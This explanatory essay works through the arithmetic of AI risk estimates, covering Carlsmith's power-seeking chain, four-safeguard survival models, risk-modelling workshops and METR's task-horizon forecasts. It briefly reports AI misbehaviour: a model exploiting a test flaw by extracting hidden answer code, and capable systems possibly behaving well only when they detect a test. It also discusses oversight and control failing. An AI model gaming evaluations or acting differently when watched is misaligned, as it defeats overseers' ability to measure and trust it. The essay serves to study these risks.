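If a company has a 50% chance of building a dangerous system, and a 20% chance of releasing the system if it builds one, the chance that it does both is 10%. In a longer chain, each factor takes all the earlier steps as given:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, if A) × P(C, if A and B).

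The steps don't have to be independent for this to work, because each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps. But at each step the forecaster has to imagine that all the earlier ones have already happened, however unlikely that seemed at the start.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which circulated in 2021 before it was published. It concerns AI systems that make plans and consider in them what power over people would do for them. These systems also have what Carlsmith calls advanced capability, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes as outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, engineering, military strategy and persuasion. Each probability in the table assumes that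 the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
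| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%. Modest changes to all the factors change the product a lot. Raising each by a fifth, capped at 100%, gives 13.5%, and lowering each by a fifth gives 1.3%. When Carlsmith tried low-end and high-end values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also tried a shorter argument with three premises and again got about 5%, but he doubted that this removed much bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

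Carlsmith later raised the total to about 10%, apparently without publishing new values for the six factors. Expecting powerful AI sooner can't explain the whole increase, because the product would rise only to 7.9% even if the first premise were certain. He must also have become more pessimistic about a later step, or else revised the total directly. In the latter case, the estimate no longer came from the chain, although the chain still helps other people see what they would have to dispute.

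### Linked steps and missing routes

Multiplying many steps can produce a low number by accident. Suppose six things must all happen for a catastrophe, and a forecaster who considers each on its own gives it 50%. Multiplying these gives 1.6%. But all six may depend on one unknown fact, such as whether advanced AI is hard to control. Say the forecaster thinks that "hard" and "easy" are equally likely, and that each step has a 90% chance if control is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step still has a 50% chance on its own, but the chance of all six is

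½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 26.6%,

which is 17 times higher. The multiplication rule gives the same answer if the forecaster follows it properly. Once the first step has happened, control is probably hard, so the second step deserves 82% instead of 50%. The third deserves 89%, and the rest about 90% each. Someone who enters 50% six times has left out the conditions that make the rule valid.

A chain also covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith excluded catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong people power, and those from misalignment that doesn't involve seeking power. If three routes each have a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe and are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%. It would be 15% if no two could happen together, and 5% if a common cause made either all three happen or none.

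Both mistakes make the estimate too low. An analyst who calculates the probability of survival instead can make the estimate of doom too high by requiring too many things to go right. If humanity survived only by succeeding at four tasks in a row, each with a 50% chance, the probability of doom would be 93.75%. That figure is much too high if people could fail at one of the tasks and still recover.

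Engineers build a fault tree by starting from the disaster and working backwards through the failures that could cause it, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains. An AND gate joins failures that must all occur, and an OR gate joins failures that are each sufficient. An event tree works forwards from a first accident through the success or failure of each safety system. Carlsmith's argument is a single branch of such a tree. A full estimate would also need the other branches and the overlaps between them.

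### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round and ask how humanity might survive. They built the model, described earlier, in which any one of four safeguards is enough: a technical ceiling on AI, a ban, alignment or oversight. They compare it to tossing four biased coins, where humanity is safe as soon as one lands heads. Doom therefore has the probability

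P(ceiling fails) × P(ban fails, if the ceiling fails) × P(alignment fails, if both fail) × P(oversight fails, if all three fail).

The philosophers calculated the total for people with different views. For example, the total is 6.25% if every safeguard has a 50% chance of working. Every percentage in the table except the last is the chance that a safeguard works if the ones before it have failed.

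| Type of person | Ceiling | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist thinks each safeguard is nine times as likely to work as the pessimist does, and the two estimates of doom differ by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561. People with ranges in mind get wide ranges back. Someone who gives each safeguard between a 5% and a 25% chance should put doom between 32% and 81%. (The paper's lower figure of 24% is a slip, since 0.75⁴ is 0.32.)

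These totals cannot be compared directly with Carlsmith's. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, whereas he stopped at 2070. Their "doom" includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a future in which AI governs but allows people considerable personal freedom, though many would count that as permanent disempowerment.

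The long period matters to their case against oversight because human supervisors, shutdown switches and lie detectors for AI can all fail occasionally, and small risks accumulate. To have a 90% chance of lasting 3,000 years, humanity would need to keep the yearly risk to about 1 in 28,000. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that any safety method can stay that reliable as AI grows more powerful. Even if AI helps with safety, they argue, there will be periods when its new abilities exceed what the defences can handle. This is a good reason to doubt that oversight has a 90% chance of working for millennia, but a weaker reason to doubt it over the next few decades, the period most p(doom) estimates cover.

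Cappelen and colleagues conclude that doom has a probability of at least 5%. If the chance that a ceiling or a ban saves humanity is at most 80%, there is at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. To keep doom under 5%, the chance that alignment or oversight then saves humanity must be more than 75%, which they consider a strong claim. It is weaker than it sounds, because the moderate optimist, who gives alignment a 50% chance and oversight a 50% chance if alignment fails, already reaches exactly 75%. Slightly better odds on either one, or a little more confidence in a ceiling, would bring the probability of doom under 5%.

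Cappelen and colleagues argue that their framing shifts the burden of proof to optimists, who have to explain which safeguard will work and why. This usefully corrects debates in which only pessimists have to give a detailed account. But the framing doesn't supply the four probabilities, and the philosophers' objections to each safeguard are reasons to lower the estimated chance that it works, not measurements of that chance.

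### Grossi's reply

As described earlier, Grossi raised this model's 6.25% to 9.4% or 10.4% by dividing oversight into different kinds. The first change is a rise of half, although the paper calls it "roughly a 33% increase". (The increase is a third of the new figure.)

A single unknown accounts for all these results. Let *q* be the chance that oversight works once the other three safeguards have failed. If those three each have a 50% chance, then

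P(doom) = 12.5% × (1 − *q*).

Cappelen and colleagues' moderate optimist has a *q* of 50%. Grossi lowers it first to 25% and then to about 17%, arguing that the best way to watch powerful AI is probably with other AI, which won't help if nobody can align AI.

The direction of the change is plausible, but Grossi's numbers are inconsistent. Grossi assumes that aligned AI always makes oversight work, so if alignment has a 50% chance, oversight by AI must succeed half the time. But 50% is also Grossi's total for oversight of every kind, which leaves no chance of success for methods that work without aligned AI. On those assumptions *q* is 0 and doom is 12.5%. A defender of the original model can reply that its 50% already accounts for the failure of alignment. The dispute therefore depends on how well people could control misaligned AI without help from trustworthy AI, and dividing up the possibilities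 cannot settle that.

Grossi also objects that trying one safeguard can change the odds that the next one works. Suppose an accident frightens governments into restricting AI research, and funding dries up. A powerful system arrives anyway, mostly because AI has been improving itself. By then, human researchers have fallen behind on methods for controlling it, so the attempted ban has made oversight less likely to work. Grossi compares this with nuclear power, where accidents slowed research that might have produced safer reactors.

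Cappelen and colleagues describe an interaction in the other direction, in which good early oversight could prevent a ban. For example, if safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030, governments may see no need for a ban, and a stronger system may defeat the same technology ten years later.

The multiplication rule can handle both stories if the conditions are specific enough. "No ban" covers worlds where nobody tried to pass a ban and worlds where an attempt failed, and the probability of oversight may differ between the two. The analyst can estimate each probability separately and weight it by how likely that kind of world is. This requires guessing more numbers, with even less evidence for each.

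Unlisted safeguards make the problem worse. Cappelen and colleagues say that "other survival stories" could be added, but leave this to the reader. Grossi included this catch-all in his calculations, which lowered the probability of doom to 3.1% or 0.4%. If *c* is the chance that something unlisted saves humanity after the four named safeguards fail, the total becomes 6.25% × (1 − *c*). Bringing it under 1% would take a *c* of more than 84%, and nobody can check whether that is too high.

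Grossi adds that the unknown safeguards may be linked to one another or to the known ones, so they might all fail together. Listed safeguards may also have unlisted ways to fail, which would push the estimate back up. An estimate without a catch-all is best read as conditional on the list being complete.

### Does uncertainty make low risk likelier?

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by a health economist, argues that people who multiply the probabilities of the steps overestimate the risk because they ignore how unsure they are about each probability. The essay borrows a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord applied to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no alien civilisations if there should be many.

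The economist asked 42 people, mostly readers of online forums where AI risk is a common topic, about six steps that resemble Carlsmith's. All of the answers were conditional on someone inventing AI with general, human-like ability. The average answers ranged from 57%, for AI growing powerful enough to disempower nearly everyone, to 97%, for strong incentives to build and use it. The six averages multiply to 18.7%, reasonably close to the average of 23.2% that the same people gave when asked directly for the overall risk.

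A simulation then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this thousands of times. More than half of the results were below 3%, and their geometric mean of odds was about 1.6%, which the essay gives as the best estimate of the risk.

The results cluster at the low end because one very low factor makes the whole product low, and no other factor can make up for it, since none can be higher than 100%. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%.

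Suppose a catastrophe takes two independent steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 1% or 99%. This gives four equally likely cases.

| Step one | Step two | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 99% | 0.99% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.99% |
| 99% | 99% | 98.01% |

The essay is right that most of the possibilities are safe, since the risk is below 1% in three of the four cases and the median is 0.99%. But for someone who doesn't know which case is real, the probability of catastrophe is the mean, which is 25%. If there were 400 planets, with 100 in each row of the table, about 100 would be lost, 98 of them from the last row. The geometric mean of odds, which gives the essay's 1.6%, would give only 2.6% here, and insurance priced at that rate would not cover the expected losses.

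The 25% is also what a forecaster would get by calling each step 50% and multiplying. This is no coincidence. When steps are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so uncertainty about the steps doesn't lower the overall probability at all. In the essay's simulation, the mean was about 9.6%, six times the headline figure. (It falls short of 18.7% because the essay averaged the answers for each step with the geometric mean of odds, which here gave higher values than the ordinary mean.)

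The comparison with alien life fails at the same point. If a coin toss decided whether the galaxy has a million civilisations or none, the expected number would be 500,000, but there would still be a 50% chance of none, so the average is a misleading guide to whether any exist. With AI, the quantity being averaged is already a probability of catastrophe, so its mean is the probability we want.

The simulation's other weakness is that it combines answers from different people. In the example with two steps, suppose one fact about AI decides both, so both are 1% or both are 99%. The overall risk is then 49%, almost twice as high as when the steps are independent. The survey answers seem to be linked in a similar way, since a person who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about others. In reply to a critic, the economist instead multiplied each respondent's own six answers,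 and the mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%.

An average of 10% can describe a world that is certainly in moderate danger, or one that is probably safe but has a small chance of being in extreme danger. Research can help only in the second case, by discovering whether the world is safe or in extreme danger. The step about whether AI could go on to disempower humanity may be a good place to look, because self-described experts in the survey averaged 76% on it, against 57% for all respondents, a wider gap than on any other step.

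### Risk models in 2026

Two papers from autumn 2026 try to make such chains more rigorous, but neither gives a probability of existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) examines six barriers that might have to fail for a misaligned system to cause a permanent catastrophe. People might fail to align the system, to notice the problem in tests, to contain the system, to govern its use, to intervene in time, and to recover.

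They warn against treating this as a universal formula. People can do harm with a system that follows its instructions perfectly, so good alignment does not protect against misuse. For the same reason, they object to scores that multiply a system's capability by its autonomy, its access to the outside world and other factors. A system with no autonomy would score zero, even though a person could still do great harm with its advice.

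Their own accounting splits the risk into two branches:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(disaster) × P(permanent loss, if disaster) + P(existential catastrophe without a disaster).

"Disaster" here means a civilisation-scale catastrophe. The formula extends Baum's by adding a term for losses that occur without any single disaster, such as people gradually handing over decisions to AI until they can't take them back. For example, suppose a disaster has a 10% chance and leads to permanent loss in 5% of cases, and gradual loss of control has a 2% chance. The total is 2.5%, and four-fifths of it comes from gradual loss of control, which a model of disasters alone would leave out.

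Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that the chance of recovery can be a misleading measure of progress. Suppose there is an 8% chance of a disaster that humanity would recover from and a 2% chance of one that it wouldn't. A new safeguard cuts both chances to 1%. Existential risk from disasters has halved, but the chance of recovering if a disaster happens has fallen from 80% to 50%, because the safeguard mostly prevented recoverable disasters.

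A month earlier, Jackson and colleagues had reported on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to build quantitative models of AI risk. Their report covers AI-assisted cyberattacks, attacks with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and some cases of AI escaping control. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies already calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but no agreed standard exists.

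The report compares two approaches. In one, analysts choose a typical attack and estimate how often people will attempt it, how likely they are to complete each step, and how much damage they would do. They then estimate how much an AI system would change each number. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each factor to the ones it influences. This makes the dependencies explicit but requires many more numbers. A yes-or-no factor with three yes-or-no influences requires 8 conditional probabilities, and one with ten requires 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they can't easily represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

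The main technical problem for any of these models is that factors can be linked. Five factors have 10 pairs that might be linked, and ten factors have 45. Jackson and colleagues write that most current models assume the factors are independent and that this is "rarely justified". For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it from defenders. If an attacker needs to do both, multiplying the two success rates as if they were unrelated underestimates the chance of doing both, for the same reason as in the six-step example.

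The workshop also discussed scenarios that models leave out. Analysts can model only a few scenarios, so many current results may be lower bounds on the total risk. Analysts can still use such a bound to show that one safeguard is better than another, but not that a system is safe, since the danger may lie in a scenario that nobody modelled. The total can also be too high if an analyst overestimates the risk from the scenarios in the model.

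### Which numbers have data behind them?

Jackson and colleagues sort the inputs of these models into three kinds, each with its own faults.

| Kind of input | Examples | Main faults |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Benchmarks, simulated attacks, trials in which novices use AI | They show that an ability exists more than how often people will use it, and a model may detect that it is in a test |
| Historical | Incident databases, reports on cyberattacks | Reporting is patchy and often doesn't record what the AI contributed |
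| Expert judgement | Structured interviews, panels of forecasters, AI systems standing in for experts | Few people know both AI and the field at risk, and without data they have little to base a number on |

Experts often turn the other two kinds into the estimates the model needs. For example, a benchmark might show that an AI system solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises, and experts then have to estimate from that the chance that a criminal group using the system breaks into a power company. Using AI systems as the experts is cheaper, but it means relying on the technology to assess its own risks. Participants in the workshop also disagreed about how far to trust the results.

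Researchers can test some individual steps. For example, they can measure how much better novices do with access to an AI system than without it, then compare the result with the risk model's assumption. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, and how often they stop it once they have detected it. If both rates were 90% in realistic trials, people would catch and stop 81% of cases. The data would support that figure only for the systems and conditions in the trials, and a more capable system might behave well whenever it detected a test.

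Nobody can check a whole chain this way, because the catastrophes in these models have never happened. Jackson and colleagues propose weaker checks, such as varying each input to see which ones change the result, and building several models with different assumptions to see whether they agree.

The later premises in Carlsmith's six-step chain have less evidence behind them. Measured trends in AI ability bear on whether people can build such systems by 2070, and companies' spending is evidence about the incentives to build them. Experiments can show how hard it is to align today's systems, but applying the results to much more capable ones takes judgement. Accidents and tests offer some evidence on whether deployed systems will seek power and do damage. There is no data on whether such power-seeking would grow until it disempowered humanity, so Carlsmith's 40% for that step is a credence.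 The 95% for the final step depends partly on what makes a future worth having, which no experiment could measure.

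## How are dates for advanced AI calculated?

Carlsmith's chain begins with a 65% chance that people could build power-seeking AI affordably by 2070, which is one point on a timeline. Forecasters have calculated timelines by three methods, each of which depends heavily on one number that nobody has measured. The methods are based on how long researchers have tried and failed to build advanced AI, how much computing power the human brain uses, and how fast AI is improving at tasks that people have been timed doing.

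### Counting years of failure

Researchers date the founding of AI as a field to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. One of the field's aims since then has been artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. Someone who knew only that researchers had been trying for 70 years without success could calculate a probability of success with Laplace's rule of succession, the formula for the unknown coin.

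The rule assumes that each year has the same unknown chance of success, and that every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the outset. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2), and the chance of failing for another *m* years is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

After 70 years without AGI, the chance of another 30 without it is 71/101, so the chance of AGI within 30 years is about 30%. If the count starts in 2012, when neural networks began to dominate the field, there are only 14 years without AGI. The chance of 30 more is then 15/45, and the chance of AGI within 30 years rises to 67%.

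In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) applied Laplace's rule to the 64 years from 1956 to 2020 and got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. He then rejected the calculation, mainly because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success on the first try. In 1956, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. If each try were a month instead of a year, it would have given a 50% chance within the first month.

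Davidson fixes this by choosing a more sensible starting chance. In the simplest version, if the chance in the first year is 1 in *X*, the chance after *n* years without success is 1 in (*X* + *n*). Laplace's rule is the case where *X* is 2. The table applies this formula to the 30 years from 2026.

| Chance of success in the first year | AGI within 30 years, counting from 1956 | AGI within 30 years, counting from 2012 |
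|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 30% | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 21% |
| 1 in 300 | 7.5% | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.7% | 2.9% |

With a starting chance of 1 in 300 per year, the start date and the record of failure hardly matter, because seventy years without success lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 370. Davidson's calculation shows that AI's long history of disappointment is weak evidence that AGI is far off, though people often cite it. Anyone who gives AGI a very low probability must have thought from the beginning that it would probably take centuries.

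The result therefore depends almost entirely on the starting chance, which Davidson had to estimate from other technologies. He looked at groups such as ambitious inventions that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and inventions that transformed work and society. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and acknowledged that other people would choose differently. The professor faced the same reference class problem when he wanted to know his chance of living to 80.

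Calendar years may also be a poor way to count tries at building AGI, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960, with vastly more computing power. With Davidson's central starting chance, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4% if each year counts as a try. It rises to 8% if each try is a fixed percentage increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI, and to 15% if each is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. These probabilities are higher because both inputs were growing fast, so many more tries would fit into the years to 2036.

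Davidson gave each of these three versions a weight of 30% and left 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He wrote that he had set these weights by intuition. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18% by 2036.

One objection is that research isn't a lottery with the same odds in every draw, because researchers build on earlier results. Davidson replies that the same mathematics can describe a person's uncertainty about the total effort AGI will need, without assuming a lottery. This answers the objection but doesn't make the estimate better informed. Davidson imagined someone isolated since 1956 who received only yearly figures on researchers and computing power, plus the news that AGI had not arrived. That person would not know that AI can now write software and prove theorems. People who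 know this can use the 8% as a starting point, but they still need a way to turn that knowledge into a date.

### Comparing computers with brains

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to use biology to estimate when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI and when somebody could afford it.

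Cotra started from an estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which could be wrong by several factors of ten. At that rate, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first billion seconds, or 32 years. Training an AI would take about that many operations if it required as much computation as a human does to grow up, and about 10⁴¹ if it required as much as the evolution of every animal with a nervous system. Cotra also considered several estimates in between, based on how much data a neural network the size of a brain might need. She then projected falling hardware prices, better algorithms and larger budgets. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

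The evolution estimate is 10¹⁷ times the lifetime estimate. If usable computing power grew tenfold every two years, it would take 34 years to get from the lower estimate to the higher one. Better data on hardware prices could make the growth rate more precise, but they couldn't show how much computing power transformative AI needs. Google's language model PaLM passed the lifetime estimate in 2022, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and it was not transformative. This was little surprise to Cotra, who had given that estimate a weight of only 5%.

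In the same year Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040, partly because she came to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world. The method is now mostly of historical interest, but it was useful when AI systems were too weak for anyone to measure their progress towards human work directly. Cotra has since joined METR, a nonprofit that measures this progress.

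### How METR measures the task horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced the task horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a set success rate, measured in human working time. An AI with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a computer can score automatically. It pays professionals to do them as quickly as possible and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Where nobody has produced a reliable time, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took. Each AI then attempts every task six times, and METR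 fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the length of the task, *H* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the probability is one half. If *b* is 1, the AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks a quarter as long as *H*, and 20% of the time at tasks four times as long.

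The 50% success rate is an average across tasks on which a model's results vary widely. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it for the time an AI can work unattended. AI systems are usually several times faster than a person at the tasks they can do. The people METR timed knew nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced employee might need much less time. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

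### The latest values

The best models of early 2025 had a 50% horizon of about one hour. By November, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts predicting in January that the horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one in five chance of more than 40 hours. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By early March, Cotra thought her prediction was much too low.

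Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks long enough to separate strong models from very strong ones, and the completion times for many of the longest are estimated rather than measured. Its ends are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at the recent rate.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's ability. METR still judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and focused on the wrong measures of success.

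Cheating also makes a model's horizon harder to measure. METR (2026) found that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the answer. The horizon is longer if METR counts such runs as successes than if it counts them as failures, but neither choice measures how well the model would have done without cheating.

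In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and with open-ended ones that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse where success was hard to define. METR's staff asked the models to design new tests for AI systems and judged none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kapoor, the computer scientist who doubts that AI risk estimates can inform policy, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the result.

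This matters for dates because developers train models largely by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which are also the problems METR can most easily score. A curve based on them may rise faster than AI's usefulness at other work. As one measure of the difference, METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests in a popular benchmark.

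### Extending the trend

METR's original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After enlarging its set of tasks, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196.5 days (about six and a half months) for the whole period and 130.8 days (a little over four months) since 2023. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. It also rejected an S-shaped curve, which flattens out, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential, so the fit can't rule out a later slowdown.

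Forecasting a date requires a target. A common one is for AI to complete tasks that take a month of full-time work, or 167 hours. Going from one-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks takes log₂(167), or about 7.4, doublings in task length. Counting from early 2025, AI would reach the target in mid-2029 if each doubling takes seven months (52 months in total), or in autumn 2027 if each takes four months (30 months in total).

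The doubling time may itself change. Suppose the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The total time for all of them is then

7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months.

Infinitely many doublings fit into those 70 months, so the calculated horizon becomes infinite on a definite date.

| Doubling time | From one hour to a working month | Horizon becomes infinite |
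|---|---|---|
| Seven months, constant | 52 months | Never |
| Seven months, each 5% shorter than the last | 44 months | After 140 months |
| Seven months, each 10% shorter than the last | 38 months | After 70 months |
| Four months, constant | 30 months | Never |
| Four months, each 10% shorter than the last | 22 months | After 40 months |

In the rows that start at seven months, the date for a working month varies by little more than a year. The date for unlimited ability ranges from under six years to never, and it depends on a rate of shrinkage that a few years of noisy data can't determine precisely.

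An AI would have an infinite horizon if it had all the skills that longer tasks require, because no task would be too long for it. Someone who can manage a five-year project can probably manage a ten-year one, so the skills that separate one-year tasks from two-year tasks may be fewer than those that separate one-hour tasks from two-hour ones. This makes it plausible that doublings eventually get easier, but it doesn't show when that would start or how quickly it would happen.

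Errors in METR's measurements affect the trend less than they affect the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including the attempts that failed. Every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that error multiplied every horizon by the same factor, it would not change the slope, but it would move a forecast date by 1.2 doublings, which is about five months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one. The slope could be wrong if METR's strongest testers did the hardest tasks, because METR would then have underestimated the length of those tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to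 check this.

Data on work inside AI companies give a more serious reason for doubt. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with horizons inferred from the same models' benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would equal about five doublings, which would delay the forecast by 20 months if each doubling took four months. But Naam also found that the gap was growing. If so, horizons on real work are growing more slowly than those inferred from benchmarks, and adding a fixed delay would not correct the forecast. The inferred horizons are extrapolated from an index of benchmark scores, not measured by METR, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation.

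### AI 2027 and the dispute over its curve

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future. In it, AI systems take over coding early in 2027, speed up AI research, and become superintelligent by around the end of that year. The group thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians were later, as usually happens when a distribution has a long tail of late dates.

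One of the scenario's forecasting models extended METR's trend to the horizon at which AI could replace a company's best programmers, a level the authors had to guess. They gave substantial weight to a curve in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. They also assumed AI would speed up research along the way, which brought the date forward. A second model estimated when AI would master a difficult research benchmark, then added the time needed to close each gap between the benchmark and real work. A third model covered the period from superhuman programmers to superintelligence. It estimated how long each stage would take human researchers and divided that by how much faster AI could make the work.

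titotal, a physicist who writes under that name, published a long critique. One of its main targets was the accelerating curve, which reaches infinity on a fixed date almost regardless of what AI can do today. The arithmetic bears this out. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one is 10% shorter, the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months whether it starts at an hour or at a second. The number most people would expect to matter, AI's present ability, drops out of the long-run answer.

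titotal also objected that the curve fits the past badly. If someone runs it backwards from early 2025, each earlier doubling has to be slower than the one after it. The 11 doublings that took models from about two seconds in 2019 to about an hour would have needed almost 13 years, when in fact they took six. A defender can say that the acceleration has only just begun, but then the historical trend provides no evidence for it.

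In reply, Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected errors in the model, but he defended faster-than-exponential growth. He argued that an AI able to do everything people can do has no finite horizon, so the curve must at some point rise faster than any exponential. Under that definition of the horizon, he is right that this must happen before such AI exists. But the faster growth might begin at a horizon of a day or of ten years, and the forecast date depends on which. titotal's criticism of the curve therefore still seems to me to hold, although it doesn't support any particular later date.

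### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the same group, by then called the AI Futures Project, replaced the old models with the AI Futures Model. It tracks "effective compute", which is the computing power used for training, adjusted for better software. A forecaster estimates how much effective compute AI needs to reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. As AI approaches that point, it does more of the research, which raises effective compute faster. The model repeats the calculation thousands of times with different inputs, and the spread of results forms a timeline.

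The new model put full automation of coding about three years later than the old ones had. Its results still depended heavily on whether doublings get easier or harder. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing this one input, out of 33, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In the note, Kwa builds an alternative with eight inputs that predicts AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. A simpler model is easier to check and less likely to fit noise in the data, but it can leave out something important.

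This sensitivity helps explain why the forecasts are so wide. In January 2026, two of the project's authors gave 80% ranges for the arrival of superintelligence that ran from 2027 or 2028 to beyond 2160. Small changes in the inputs can make the horizon infinite within a few years, or make each doubling slower than the last and push the date back by decades. The wide range accurately reflects what the model can show, but headlines usually give only the median.

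In summer 2026 the project added a method that doesn't use the horizon. It uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, so an uplift of 2 means they finish in half the time. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

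The calculated date depends on present uplift, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees estimated it at about 4 in a survey, and an uplift of 4 gives 13 months. A METR study of programmers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them had been less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.04 gives 44 months. Kokotajlo was encouraged that he got roughly the same date from uplift, the horizon and company revenue, but he had chosen the inputs for all three, so they were less independent than they appeared.

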